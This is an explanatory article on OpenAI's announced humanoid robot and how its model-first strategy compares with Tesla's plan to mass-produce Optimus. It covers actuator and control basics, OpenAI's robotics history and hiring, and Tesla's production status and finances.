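# OpenAI's planned humanoid robot compared with Tesla Optimus, XPENG IRON and other humanoids

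## What OpenAI announced and what a humanoid robot is made of

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, is developing a humanoid robot, a machine with a roughly human shape that usually has two arms with hands, a head with cameras, and two legs. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, confirmed the plan on the Sources podcast on 1 September 2026. In an interview that Fortune published on 12 September, he predicted "a cool demo in 2027". OpenAI is entering the field late. Tesla has worked for years on a humanoid called Optimus, the Chinese carmaker XPENG has one called IRON, and several other companies already sell theirs.

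### What Altman said, and when

According to humanoid.guide's *OpenAI confirms it will build its own humanoid robot*, Altman was asked on a podcast whether OpenAI was developing humanoids or machines for data centres, and he answered "Both." He added, "We will definitely do a humanoid," and said other shapes would come too.

Altman makes the usual robotics argument for the human shape. People have designed doors, keyboards and tools around their own bodies, so a machine with the same reach and similar hands can use them without changes. 凤凰网's *奥尔特曼：OpenAI肯定会研发人形机器人* (2026), a Chinese report from 3 September, says he added that OpenAI will design something else for jobs where a human shape brings no practical advantage. In the same report, he puts industrial work, such as building and maintaining data centres, ahead of homes, although he expects everyone to own a robot eventually. The Decoder's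 *OpenAI starts with infrastructure robots* had described the same order earlier in the year, when OpenAI was advertising robotics jobs.

Reports disagree about where Altman said "definitely". Mossalgue, in *Altman says OpenAI will build humanoids, opening a path beyond software*, credits the word to a TIME interview of 26 August, which would make the announcement six days older. The Sources podcast is the better attribution, because humanoid.guide and 凤凰网 both place the quotation there. Sources' *Trailer* for the episode also listed robots among the subjects and gave 1 September as the release date. (凤凰网 has 2 September, probably because of the time difference with China.) The mix-up is understandable because Heath hosts the podcast and also wrote TIME's profile of OpenAI, *Inside OpenAI’s Reboot* (Heath, 2026), from long interviews with its leaders. Altman may well have told him the same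 thing on both occasions.

The 2027 date came up in an hour-long interview with Altman on 11 September, which *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview* (Shontell, 2026) describes as dealing with the dangers of AI and OpenAI's plans to go public. A Russian report published the day after Shontell's article, *«Мы покажем что-то впечатляющее». Глава OpenAI анонсировал человекоподобного робота собственной разработки* (Dexter, 2026), adds that Altman does not expect robots to be walking the streets for several more years, but that OpenAI will show something impressive. So the 2027 date is for a demonstration, and Altman expects everyday use to come years later.

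Most English-language readers seem to have learned of OpenAI's plan from news reports in October. On 17 October, Parvez (2026) covered it for Engadget in *OpenAI is building a humanoid robot*, with a summary line that compared OpenAI with Tesla and XPENG, "already working on humanoids". Gulf Times' *OpenAI confirms plans to build humanoid robot* (2026) followed on 19 October and named the same two rivals. A day later, the Bangladeshi site bdnews24 retold an India Today story as *OpenAI enters humanoid robot race as Altman teases demo for 2027* (2026), quoting from both September interviews. The October coverage added the comparison with rivals and slightly exaggerated what Altman had promised. The "cool demo" became a "debut" in Ubergizmo's *OpenAI Announces Humanoid Robot Debut For 2027* (2026), and on the Israeli site ynet, גינזבורג (2026), in *ChatGPT מקבל גוף*, wrote of a first prototype.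 Altman may turn out to mean a prototype, but he had promised only a demo, which could be a good deal less than a finished machine.

Shao (2026) reported in *OpenAI disbands its robotics team* that OpenAI dissolved its stand-alone robotics group in November and moved the staff into its main research and applied divisions. The company told Fortune that it remains committed to general-purpose robots, and Shao still gives 2027 as Altman's target for a first public demonstration.

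As of early December 2026, OpenAI has not shown a prototype, published specifications, named a price or a manufacturing partner, or set a release date. Koetsier (2026) noted the missing prototype and ship date in September in *OpenAI Is Making A Humanoid Robot. Sam Altman Says Everyone Should Have One*. It is also not known what the robot will do in the demonstration, what its first job will be, or who will assemble it. Its hardware therefore cannot yet be compared with that of other humanoids.

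### The body

A humanoid's skeleton is a chain of stiff parts connected by powered joints. Each joint is moved by an actuator, which is a motor with its gears, sensors and cooling. McKinsey estimates that actuators make up 40 to 60 percent of the cost of a humanoid's parts, according to Forbes, as cited by Humanoid.guide.

The gears convert an electric motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong rotation a joint needs. A robot holding a 5-kilogram box with its arm straight out, 0.6 metres from the shoulder, needs a turning force, or torque, of about 29 newton-metres at the shoulder (5 × 9.8 × 0.6), not counting the weight of the arm. If the motor produces 0.5 newton-metres, a 100-to-1 gear raises that to 50, less friction, and cuts the speed a hundredfold.

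The drawback of gearing is that the motor's inertia, as felt at the joint, grows with the square of the gear ratio, so here it is ten thousand times larger. An outside push barely moves such a joint, which hardly matters for lifting boxes but is a problem when a hand bumps into something fragile. Weight matters too, because the shoulder has to lift the elbow's motor as well as the box. Designers therefore want high torque density, meaning a lot of torque per kilogram. A motor that holds a load in place does no mechanical work but keeps drawing current and heating up, which is why cooling is part of the definition.

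Degrees of freedom are the number of independent movements a robot or a hand can make. An elbow that only bends has one, and a shoulder has three. Putting a hand at any point within reach, at any angle, takes six, three for position and three for angle. A human arm has seven between shoulder and wrist, and the extra one lets a person keep a palm flat on a table while swinging the elbow.

Hands add many degrees of freedom to a humanoid. A simple two-jaw gripper has one degree of freedom, and a human hand has more than twenty. A dexterous hand, which has several fingers and can handle varied objects and tools, falls somewhere between. Its motors have to fit in the palm, or in the forearm with cords running to the fingers. Each extra degree of freedom adds a motor, some weight and a part that can break, and makes the hand harder to control, so a higher number on a specification sheet is not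 automatically better.

The battery limits how long the robot can work on one charge. As an illustration, a robot that draws 500 watts on average would empty a 2-kilowatt-hour battery in four hours. A bigger battery would last longer but add weight for the legs to carry. The onboard computer also runs on the battery. At least the fast parts of control have to run on board, because a robot in mid-step cannot wait for a slow network.

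A humanoid's sensors include cameras that capture its surroundings, encoders that measure the angle of each joint, and an inertial unit in the torso that measures tilt and acceleration, like the one in a phone. Many humanoids also have force sensors at the wrists or ankles, and some have touch sensors in the fingertips.

### From an instruction to a movement

The software that runs this body usually comes in layers because some tasks need faster responses than others. A standing robot behaves roughly like an upside-down pendulum. If its centre of mass is at height *h* and drifts a distance *x* ahead of the ankles, gravity accelerates the drift in proportion to *x*: *x″* = (*g*/*h*)·*x*. At a height of 0.9 metres, an uncorrected lean of one centimetre grows to about 14 centimetres within a second. By then the robot has to take a step or fall. A large neural network that interprets pictures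 and language can easily take a large fraction of a second to produce one answer, so it cannot also keep the robot upright.

Figure, an American humanoid maker that once worked with OpenAI, presented its Helix system in February 2025. According to Mossalgue, Helix separates slower visual and language processing from faster motor control.

Suppose a technician in a data centre tells a humanoid to plug the loose cable into the empty port.

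First, a model that handles both language and images has to work out which cable is loose, which port is empty and whether the plug fits. It then breaks the job into steps: walk to the rack, grasp the cable just behind the plug, turn the plug the right way round, push it in and check that it has seated. This interpretation stage most resembles what a chatbot already does.

A vision-language-action model then carries out each step. This is a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction in words and outputs robot movements. It is one kind of policy, the general name for a trained program that turns what a robot senses into its next movements. Given the current images and the words "grasp the cable behind the plug", the model outputs target positions for the arm and finger joints over the next fraction of a second, then repeats the process with new images. This repetition is essential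 because a limp cable lies differently every time and shifts as the fingers close on it, so no programmer could write out the movement in advance.

Underneath, low-level control turns those targets into motor torque, hundreds or thousands of times a second. A common rule treats every joint as a spring with a damper:

torque = *K*p × (target angle − actual angle) − *K*d × joint speed

The two constants set how stiffly the joint pulls towards its target and how strongly it resists fast motion. The same layer also keeps the robot balanced. When the arm reaches for the cable, the robot's weight moves forward, so the controller shifts the hips back and presses down through the toes. In this kind of design, the vision-language-action model has no outputs for the hips or toes.

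The last centimetre is the hardest. The fingers now hide the plug from the cameras, and if the plug is a millimetre off, it catches on the rim of the port. The joint then stops while its targets keep advancing, and under the spring rule the widening gap makes the arm push harder until something bends. To avoid this, engineers can make the joints softer for the insertion and feed the force at the wrist back into the policy, so that it outputs a small retreat and another try. Afterwards the interpreting model checks the result, perhaps by looking for the port's indicator light.

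Companies divide these layers differently, and some use a single network for both interpretation and choosing movements, but splitting the work by speed is fairly common. This split makes "the robot's brain" a loose phrase. In September, Altman called the body's design "less important than really figuring out the brain", and bdnews24 explained "the brain" as the models that process sensor and camera data to plan and carry out movements. That definition covers nearly everything from receiving an instruction to moving the fingers, and a company can be far ahead on interpretation but well behind on precise hand movements.

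### Where a policy comes from

Engineers train policies instead of writing them line by line, and the training needs examples of physical movement.

In teleoperation, a person controls a robot from a distance. The operator might wear a headset and gloves, or move a matching pair of arms, while the robot copies the motion and records its camera images and joint angles. Training then adjusts the policy until it outputs much the same movements when given the same images. Figure reported using about 500 hours of such recordings for Helix, but Mossalgue points out that nobody outside the company has reproduced that number. An operator can also use the same equipment to do live work, steering the robot throughout, and people watching a video often cannot tell whether a person or the policy is controlling the robot.

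Simulation training means training a policy in a computer model of the world before it runs on a real robot. Thousands of simulated robots can practise at once, and their falls damage no hardware. OpenAI's earlier Dactyl project used simulation to train a robotic hand that could solve a Rubik's Cube. But the simulation never matches the real world exactly. Simulators handle stiff bodies on hard floors well, which suits walking, but they do worse with friction, soft materials and cables. One remedy is to vary the simulated weights, friction and delays at random, so that the policy can handle the real world as one more variation. Even so, Gulf Times lists the gap between simulated performance and reliable operation as one of the field's major remaining challenges.

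Humanoid developers all want their robots to generalise, which means succeeding on objects, places or tasks that were not in the training data. Generalisation comes in degrees. A robot that plugs in the same cable at the same rack for the thousandth time has shown almost none. Handling a stiffer cable at an unfamiliar rack in poor light is a significant achievement. If the same robot could then thread that cable through a bracket without having been trained on any examples of threading, it would begin to qualify as "general-purpose".

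### Where the companies place their bets

OpenAI treats the AI that controls the robot as the main problem and the body as secondary, though it is also recruiting engineers to design its own actuators. Tesla plans to build Optimus in volume and do much of the training afterwards, but it had not yet shipped one to a customer, according to humanoid.guide, which relies on Forbes's September reporting. XPENG is building IRON using its car technology and has shown the robot walking off a production line. Unitree, a Chinese firm whose robots have broken sprinting records, is among the makers that already sell humanoids without waiting for general-purpose AI to control them.

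## OpenAI's case for solving the robot's intelligence first

Altman defends OpenAI's model-first strategy, which puts the robot's AI ahead of its body. He argues that a human shape suits the world because people built it for their own bodies, but that the details of the body matter less than working out "the brain that makes the robot work". He adds that OpenAI is good at building that kind of model. 钛媒体's *OpenAI 曾说只做大脑，如今招了 27 个制造身体的员工*, a Chinese commentary from October, quotes the phrase about the brain from his Fortune interview.

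The argument about the human shape is weaker than it seems. Jonathan Hurst, a co-founder of the humanoid maker Agility, said in October that the shape is the easy part, and that a robot with a human form but without the matching function may miss the point of having one. A human-shaped robot can fit through a doorway, but it needs a working hand to turn the door handle.

There is a good case that a robot's brain matters more than its body. A software update can give every existing robot a better policy overnight, while improvements to an elbow design help only robots built later. A good policy can also partly make up for a clumsy body, much as a person in thick gloves can still load a dishwasher.

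Altman concedes that OpenAI's strength does not yet extend to physical work. 龙, in *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*, reports a July 2026 podcast interview in which Altman found it hard to name things that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 could not do. He still listed two gaps between such models and artificial general intelligence: they do not keep learning as they work, and they cannot do complicated physical tasks on their own. So the argument also has to assume that skill in training language models carries over to training movement, and OpenAI gave up on its one previous attempt at robotics.

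### Dactyl, and why OpenAI closed its first robotics team

The first team worked on hands. *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018) describes Dactyl, a system that taught a five-fingered Shadow Hand, an expensive research model, to turn an object over in its fingers. Dactyl used reinforcement learning, in which a policy tries movements, scores points for progress towards a goal, and gradually shifts towards the movements that scored well. It trained entirely in a simulator with randomised physics. The team thanked several colleagues for comments, including Aditya Ramesh, who was running OpenAI's robotics group eight years later.

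Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) then took on a much harder object in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*. Their main addition was automatic domain randomisation. Training begins in a single simulated world. When the policy performs well at the edge of the current range of conditions, such as with the heaviest cube or the slipperiest fingers, the program widens that range. When the policy performs poorly, the program narrows it. The policy therefore keeps training in harder worlds, and engineers don't have to guess in advance how much variation is enough. The policy also had a memory, which it used in the first moments of a trial to adjust to the particular hand it was controlling.

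An ordinary solving program worked out the turns, and the policy had to carry out each one without dropping the cube. With the hardest scrambles, the best version got at least halfway through the solution in six out of ten trials and solved it in two. It relied on sensors inside the cube to measure how far each face had turned. A full solve took about four minutes, according to *OpenAI Appears to Be Entering Its Robotics Era* (Urwin, 2025).

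Dactyl gives some support to both sides of the argument about intelligence and hardware. All the learning happened in software. *DeXtreme* (2022) later reported agile in-hand manipulation with a four-fingered hand that cost about a tenth as much as OpenAI's, and with far cheaper computing, so better training partly substituted for better hardware. But Akkaya and colleagues credited OpenAI's best robotics result, from 2019, to both a new algorithm and a custom robot platform built for machine learning.

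OpenAI shut the team down soon afterwards. *Bye Bye Bots*, a 2021 newsletter item, reports that co-founder Wojciech Zaremba revealed on a podcast that the programme had closed in October 2020. Many accounts give the year as 2021, which is when the news came out. Zaremba blamed a shortage of data. Altman has since described the closure as a question of priorities. In another July interview, translated by 茄子 (2026) in *奥尔特曼最新访谈*, he said OpenAI dropped robotics when it started GPT-3, just as it later dropped its video generator Sora to concentrate on coding agents. The two explanations are compatible, since the internet already held enormous amounts of text for GPT-3 to learn from, while nobody had a comparable stock of recorded robot movements.

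This history counts against the model-first argument. In 2020 OpenAI already had some of the world's best model builders, and it concluded that they could not make progress in robotics as quickly as in language. For the argument to hold now, something must have changed. The Decoder's *OpenAI takes another shot at building robots* suggested that synthetic data and better simulation might have eased the old data shortage, or that OpenAI had spotted a business opportunity. Altman's bet also relies on general models having become much better at interpreting scenes and planning, although that helps least with the contact between fingers and object, which was the hard part of the Dactyl project.

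### Supplying the brain for other companies' bodies

OpenAI returned to robots as an investor. 虎嗅网's *OpenAI重新组建机器人团队 27个招聘岗位揭示全栈硬件战略* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Startup Fund led a $23.5 million funding round in 2023 for 1X, a humanoid maker founded in Norway. In February 2024 OpenAI joined a $675 million round for Figure and agreed to develop AI models for Figure's humanoids, while Figure would handle the hardware. This arrangement let OpenAI pursue its model-first strategy without building a robot body.

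The agreement looked promising at first. Thirteen days after it, according to 钛媒体, Figure showed a robot that ran an OpenAI model, conversed fluently and handled objects by itself. Its successor, Figure 02, could also use OpenAI's models to talk and to interpret what it saw.

In February 2025, Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, ended the company's partnership with OpenAI. He said that making robots work in the real world at scale requires one company to develop the AI and the hardware together, and that Figure could not outsource its AI any more than it could outsource its hardware. In March 2026, he said OpenAI had been unable to maintain the daily and weekly presence that work on physical hardware requires, and had tended to use simulation instead.

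OpenAI does not seem to have publicly explained the split. Adcock had an interest in telling the story this way, because he was about to launch a competing model and needed investors to believe that Figure could manage alone. A simpler possible reason for the break is that Figure did not want to rely on a supplier that was preparing to compete with it. Urwin found that in January 2025, a month before the break, OpenAI had applied for a trademark covering "user-programmable humanoid robots".

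OpenAI kept its stake in 1X, which advertises a custom OpenAI model in its home robot, NEO. But OpenAI wants to give everyone a personal robot, which would compete with NEO for the same homes, and 钛媒体 expects 1X to face the same choice Figure did.

### The new lab

OpenAI returned to robotics in stages. Oitzman (2024), in *OpenAI is restarting its robotics research group*, reported the first step in May 2024. The company's hardware director, Caitlin Kalinowski, later advertised its first hardware jobs in robotics. McKay, in *OpenAI Posts New Hardware Robotics Jobs*, saw hints in those advertisements that OpenAI hoped to make more than a million units. Kalinowski resigned in March 2026 over OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon, objecting to surveillance and autonomous weapons rather than to the robots. The programme lost its senior hardware figure as it was expanding.

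OpenAI opened a laboratory in San Francisco in February 2025. Business Insider's *Inside OpenAI's renewed push into robotics* reports that its staff had more than quadrupled to about 100 data collectors, while 钛媒体 reports that it grew from 100 to more than 400. Business Insider spoke to insiders, so its smaller figure is safer to use.

Contractors at OpenAI's humanoid robotics lab work in shifts around the clock. Each moves a 3D-printed controller that costs under $300, and a commercial robot arm copies the motion. They use the arms to put rubber ducks in cups, load bread into toasters and fold clothes. TMTPost's *OpenAI Builds Humanoid Robotics Lab, Expands More Than Fourfold Since Launch* (2026) reported in January that people familiar with the project considered it exploratory and not central to the company's mission. Altman said "definitely" a little over seven months later.

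In March 2026 OpenAI leased a second site, a 202,000-square-foot warehouse in Richmond, across the bay. 钛媒体 infers from the building's electrical capacity, which exceeds 14,000 amps, that OpenAI will run AI chips there alongside the robots. If the supply is 480-volt three-phase, as is usual in large American industrial buildings, that comes to between 11 and 12 megawatts, enough for a small data centre. However, the previous tenant, Moxion Power, made portable batteries, so the wiring may reflect its needs more than OpenAI's plans.

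### What the job advertisements show

On 31 May 2026 Altman posted on X that OpenAI was hiring people to "program and manufacture robots that are useful for society" (Ticong, 2026, *Sam Altman Revives OpenAI’s Robotics Ambitions in Hiring Push*). The company then had 11 robotics openings. Forbes found 19 around the start of September, 虎嗅网 found 27 on 19 September, and there were still 27 in October. Some of the growth may come from different counting methods, because 虎嗅网 searched for the word "robotics" and Forbes counted positions in San Francisco.

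The actuator jobs involve the most detailed hardware work. OpenAI's *Mechanical Design Engineer, Motor Design & Prototyping* is for someone to design the fixed and spinning parts of the company's own motors, down to how the copper wire is wound. OpenAI's *Electrical Engineer, Actuator test infrastructure* and *Mechanical Engineer, Dynamometer and Actuator Testing Infrastructure* are for people to build dynamometers, test stands on which a second motor resists the actuator while instruments record its torque, speed and temperature. OpenAI's *Technical Program Manager, Actuators* covers development from first goals to readiness for production. OpenAI would need few of these people if it planned to buy finished joints from a supplier.

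Data collection, by contrast, is already a working operation. OpenAI's job listing *Field Engineer* describes "many deployed workcells", meaning stations with a robot and its equipment, and "little tolerance for downtime". OpenAI's *Operations Manager, Data Acquisition* seeks a manager who would oversee a large workforce supplied by an outside contractor and expand to more sites. OpenAI's *Operations Program Manager* lists factory measures for tracking the production of recordings, including cycle time, throughput and operator productivity.

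OpenAI's salaries also suggest that it is putting the robot's intelligence first. *OpenAI Offers Robotics Engineers Base Salaries Up to $500K* (Cross, 2026) reports that the top salary goes to a machine learning engineer who will build the systems that handle training data, while the motor designer's range ends at $318,000. This is only weak evidence, since machine learning engineers are paid more than motor designers almost everywhere. The background of Ramesh, who headed the group in September, is probably better evidence, because he made his name with the image generator DALL-E and not with machines.

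Manufacturing is further off. OpenAI's *Technical Commodity Manager*, an advertisement for a parts buyer, describes "a growing hardware company" that is doing research and development today, with the introduction of a new product to follow and then high-volume manufacturing. The buyer will have to find suppliers from scratch and help create the purchasing process. The motor designer is to reach "repeatable low-volume builds". OpenAI is also recruiting a safety engineer and a commercial lawyer for robotics, so it does seem to be thinking about a product. But none of this amounts to a production line, and the October advertisements contain no production target to compare with the earlier hints of a million units.

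The job advertisements also do not establish what the robot will look like. Guy Hoffman, a robotics professor at Cornell, read all 27 for Business Insider and concluded that OpenAI was assembling a team to design custom robots. He took mentions of batteries and laser rangefinders as a faint sign that the robot would move around without a cable, but could not tell whether it would have wheels or legs. The relatively few electronics jobs suggested to him that OpenAI would buy its cameras, microphones and laser scanners ready-made. The advertisements refer to "a broad range of robotic form factors", and without Altman's own statements, nobody could confidently infer from them that OpenAI is planning a humanoid.

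The job advertisements also show only that OpenAI wanted to hire, not whether it filled the positions, and it has reorganised the group since they appeared.

### Data centres before homes

In the May hiring post, Altman had already put infrastructure before homes and made robots that help skilled workers the short-term aim. Data centres are an obvious place to begin because OpenAI needs so many of them. In July he described the company's business as training good models, obtaining chips, finding land and power, and eventually, perhaps soon, making robots that automate the process and keep lowering the cost of power, chips and the rest of the supply chain. In the interview that 茄子 translated, he said that producing abundant machine intelligence requires robots and energy, and that people will also want these most once they have that intelligence.

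Data centres also have practical advantages. They have flat floors and standard racks, and there are no small children around. The work is worth a lot, and OpenAI can decide how much of a building to adapt to the robot. As its own first customer, OpenAI would not have to persuade anyone else to put up with an unreliable machine. 虎嗅网 points out that OpenAI would also keep every recording of the robot's successes and failures.

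However, the lab's contractors have been teaching robot arms to fold clothes and make toast. Household chores are a cheap source of varied handling practice, and some of what a policy learns from folding clothes may help it handle cables, which are also flexible. But the practice comes from arms fixed to a table, and plugging in a cable requires millimetre accuracy that folding does not. OpenAI has not published results showing that the skill transfers. Either the lab is working towards its long-term goal before its short-term one, or it expects its models to generalise much further than robot policies usually have.

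In July, Altman predicted that robots would have a moment like the launch of ChatGPT within two to three years, between mid-2028 and mid-2029. The AI Corner's *Sam Altman* stresses that, by his standard, ordinary people must be able to type an instruction and watch a robot do something hard, and that a video of a robot dog would not count. The 2027 demonstration would not count either, unless OpenAI let the public give the instructions. But people would not need to own a robot or be in the same room as one. A few dozen robots in a warehouse, taking requests over the internet, might be enough, and that would suit a company with a strong model and no factory.

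Altman also worries that robotics could fall behind, leaving AI able to do almost anything in the cloud but without the automation to act in the physical world. He called that outcome truly crazy. His concern is a reason to want capable robots soon, but it doesn't show that they are close.

### Why design actuators if the body comes second?

OpenAI is hiring people to design motor windings, which suggests that it thinks the body is hard and important. If the body were secondary, OpenAI could presumably buy a complete humanoid from Unitree or another company, or buy motors and gears from one of the many firms that sell them.

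The best reply, from 虎嗅网, is that the body limits what the model can learn. An actuator's torque determines how quickly a policy can safely move the robot. Slack in the gears reduces accuracy at the millimetre scale, and a policy that worked when the robot was cold may fail after two hours because a motor weakens as it heats up. A lab that buys its robots has to train its model to work around these faults, while a lab that designs its robots can remove a fault so that the next model has less to work around.

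Gearing shows how this works. A motor ten times as strong as the 0.5-newton-metre one in the box-lifting example would need only a 10-to-1 gear, which would multiply the motor's inertia by a hundred instead of ten thousand. The stronger motor has a heavier rotor, so the real gain is smaller than that, but the joint still gives way much more readily when the hand bumps into something. Lower friction in the gears also lets the controller estimate the contact force from the motor's current, and the policy can use that estimate. Engineers call such a joint backdrivable, and backdrivability is among the qualities OpenAI wants its actuator designers to weigh. In a trial that 虎嗅网 cites, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 19 of 20 attempts at moving blocks but only 2 of 20 at a puzzle that required precise insertion, so a model-first company would most want the hardware to help with contact.

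钛媒体 goes further and argues that OpenAI's robots are really for collecting data, which would explain why the company has set no production target. That seems doubtful, because a company that wanted only data would have little reason to tell a parts buyer about high-volume manufacturing. The lack of a finished design would explain the missing target just as well.

Supply and cost may also be motives. According to humanoid.guide, only a few suppliers make some of the precision gears and screws that humanoids need, and the magnets depend heavily on processing in China. Actuators are also the largest part of a humanoid's cost, so a company that hopes to build many robots has reason to design its own, however capable its AI model is.

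The hiring is consistent with Altman's statement that the body's design is less important than the brain, since a company can put the model first and still want a body that suits it. But the hiring counts against the stronger idea behind the 1X and Figure deals, that OpenAI could supply the intelligence and leave the machinery to others. OpenAI has adopted Adcock's view on this, though not necessarily because of him.

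When OpenAI supplied only the robot's intelligence, it could rely on its skill at training models. That skill will help much less with cutting gears, winding motors and finding suppliers, where OpenAI is starting years behind Tesla and XPENG.

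## Tesla's case for building robots in volume and training them afterwards

Tesla already has factories, parts buyers, chip designers, and engineers who have brought several car lines to full production, which is much of what OpenAI is advertising for. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, plans to build thousands of humanoids before they can do much useful work, then train them by having them practise. Most manufacturers would get the product working before building the factory.

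### Why volume comes first

Tesla (2026) explained much of the plan on its earnings call of 22 July. Musk said the goal is a robot that can do a task when someone asks for it or shows it a video, without any programming. He thinks Optimus will be the biggest product ever and the hardest one Tesla has tried to make in large numbers.

Building more robots spreads the fixed costs over more units. For example, if a company spent $2 billion on design and tooling, that would add $200,000 to the cost of each robot if it built 10,000 of them, but only $2,000 if it built a million. Raw material is much less of an obstacle. Musk says the robot weighs 70 kilograms, so a million of them would weigh about as much as 39,000 cars of 1.8 tonnes each, and Tesla delivers nearly that many cars in a week. Most of the expense is in motors, gears and electronics, which tend to get cheaper as a factory orders more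 of them.

Musk told investors, "With Optimus, there is no supply chain," although people often cite Tesla's supply chain as an advantage. When Tesla began making electric cars, it could buy wheels, mirrors and windscreens from existing suppliers. Nearly every part of Optimus is new, so Tesla has had to find and develop suppliers or make the parts itself. Karn Budhiraj, who runs Tesla's supply chain, said partners were investing in metal injection moulding, which suits small, intricate metal parts, and in flexible printed circuits. Tesla still has a good deal more buying power and experience than OpenAI.

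Musk expects production to follow an S-curve, rising slowly at first, then steeply, then levelling off. He warned that the slow stretch would be long because so many parts are new. That is probably the best reason for Tesla to build robots in volume before training them. If the slow stretch takes two years whenever it begins, a company that starts now can get through it while developing the AI, instead of adding two years after the AI is finished.

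Tesla designs its own AI processors for cars and can adapt that work for robots, which also need fast, low-power computing on board. But chip supply is a constraint, because a million robots a year would need at least a million processors, plus memory. Samsung and TSMC are building chip plants in Texas and Arizona, and Micron has promised memory, but Musk said Tesla would still run short without Terafab, a very large chip factory it is planning with SpaceX, his rocket and AI company. As of July, Tesla had not announced a site for Terafab.

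Tesla also wants to reuse its driving software. Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a neural network that turns camera images into steering, acceleration and braking. Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's vice-president of AI, said the same team was applying the same "pixels in, controls out" method to Optimus. As evidence that it works, he said Tesla's robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 miles unsupervised without a notable incident. That is too few miles to learn much about rare, serious crashes, but it does show that a camera-based network can control a machine among the public.

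It is much less clear whether the method carries over to hands. A car has only a few controls and should touch nothing except the road, while a humanoid has dozens of joints and must handle objects to be useful. Tesla's customers also bought their cars, drove them every day and showed the network how to drive. Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) reports that 1.48 million cars had FSD by the end of June, counting purchases and subscriptions. Optimus has no customers operating it every day, so Tesla has to create and pay for an equivalent supply of experience.

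For broader reasoning, Tesla can use Grok, SpaceX's language model. As Musk described it, Grok assigns tasks in Digital Optimus, a program that operates a computer screen, and a smaller Tesla network carries them out in real time. He said the physical robot will need this skill too, because it has to be able to use a touch screen. The division of labour resembles the split between interpretation and movement in other humanoids. It also gives Tesla access to a large general model without having to train one. Such arrangements can end, as OpenAI's deal with Figure did, but that seems less likely here because Musk leads both Tesla and SpaceX.

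### What Tesla has disclosed about the body

The current robot is Optimus 3, which Tesla also calls Gen 3 or V3. Musk pointed out that because it walks on two legs, it falls over if it breaks down at work, and someone then has to carry the 70-kilogram machine out "like a body".

Tesla has designed Optimus around its hand, which Musk said would match or exceed human dexterity. Elluswamy wants the robot to copy the human body closely so that it can learn from recordings of people, whereas Altman wants a human shape because doors and tools suit it. If a robot's fingers bend where a person's do, a video of someone fastening a clip translates fairly directly into targets for the robot's joints. A two-jaw gripper would have to fasten the clip differently.

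This makes the hand hard to simplify. Fewer fingers or joints would make Optimus easier to build and less likely to break, but would also make the human video Tesla hopes to train it on less useful.

Tesla designs the robot's power electronics and circuit boards, and suppliers make them. The gears are also custom. *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* (易, 2026), a Chinese report on the October results, puts the number of components at about ten thousand. That figure may be a misunderstanding. On the results call, Musk spoke of "10,000 things that have to go right", as quoted in *Musk says training Tesla's Optimus robots is like raising a toddler* (Stanciuc, 2026). Those "things" could include manufacturing steps, and 10,000 sounds more like a round number than a count of parts.

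Tesla did not give the robot's height, battery capacity, running time per charge, lifting capacity, price or number of degrees of freedom in its hands in either the July call or the accompanying update. In 2025, Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's Optimus boast in doubt as humanoid robot production plans halted* relayed a DigiTimes story that Tesla had paused parts orders because the older design had overheating joint motors, short-lived transmissions and poor battery endurance. According to the same story, the third generation had major improvements to the hands. None of this came from Tesla, and its engineers may since have fixed the motors and the battery, but durability was still a problem in October 2026.

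Tesla already plans a successor to Optimus 3. Musk said the company would build Optimus 4 in Austin, Texas, and make more of its components in-house. He gave an aspirational rate of 10 million robots a year, ten times the figure for Optimus 3, and said scaling up production would be "insanely difficult".

### When production started

On 23 July, the day after the earnings call, PYMNTS's *Tesla Says Optimus Is the First Robot That Learns by Watching* (2026) reported that Optimus had moved into production that quarter at Tesla's factory in Fremont, California. But Musk said on the call, "We will soon start production with Optimus." Tesla's update listed the Fremont line as under construction, left its capacity blank, and said the company expected to start production soon. The mistake may have arisen because Musk mentioned Optimus one sentence after a vehicle that had started production.

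PYMNTS was partly right, though, because Tesla was already making some robots. Tesla had stopped making Model S and Model X cars in early May to free the space, and it reportedly built a few dozen Optimus units a week in small test batches during the second quarter. A company can build robots for months, partly by hand, before it starts its high-volume production line.

Tesla announced the start of production with its third-quarter results on 21 October. According to 易's account of the company's update, the Fremont line had entered "early ramp" and had built the first robots to meet Tesla's standard for mass production. Tesla said the hardware and manufacturing methods still needed revision, but that the existing process had proved able to make a commercial product. It disclosed no production count, orders or revenue for Optimus, and again left the capacity column blank.

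The much-quoted figure of one million robots a year is therefore a design target. It works out to about 19,200 a week, which Musk rounds to 20,000. A factory running day and night would have to finish a robot about every 30 seconds. Tesla delivered about 1.74 million cars in the four quarters to September, so it has experience with this volume, but it and its suppliers already understood the parts in those cars.

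On the October call, Musk said that Tesla had installed most of the production line but would need at least another year to reach its full rate. *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) reports that parts of the design were still changing. Musk expected to start delivering robots to outside companies around the end of 2027, first for industrial work that is dangerous, repetitive or continuous. He told investors not to expect large sales that year.

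If everything goes well, Tesla could be making 20,000 robots a week at about the time its first outside customer receives one. That would be a strange position for a manufacturer, since at that rate the line would produce more than 80,000 robots a month. Tesla would presumably hold production back if the robots were not ready, and much of the expensive line would then stand idle.

Tesla had $43.5 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, so it can afford to wait for a while. But its car business is no longer growing quickly enough to hide the expense. *Tesla (TSLA) releases Q3 2026 financial results* (Lambert, 2026) reports flat revenue and a 56 percent fall in operating income as spending on AI and Optimus climbed. 易 puts the remaining profit at $718 million. Research and development cost $2.76 billion in the quarter, up 69 percent from a year earlier, though Tesla does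 not say how much of that went on robots. Tesla also cut its 2026 capital spending forecast from more than $25 billion to about $20 billion, without naming the projects that would get less.

### The September report

On 25 September, The Information, a subscription news site, published the most detailed account of what happens on the line. Lambert (2026) summarised it the same day in *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize*.

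The Information reported that Tesla had increased production from a few dozen robots a week in the second quarter to several hundred a week in August. Managers wanted a continuous, automated line that could build more than 1,000 a week by the end of the year, with about 20,000 as the eventual goal. Tesla had moved workers and engineers from the discontinued cars to Optimus, along with dozens more from the Model Y, its best-selling car.

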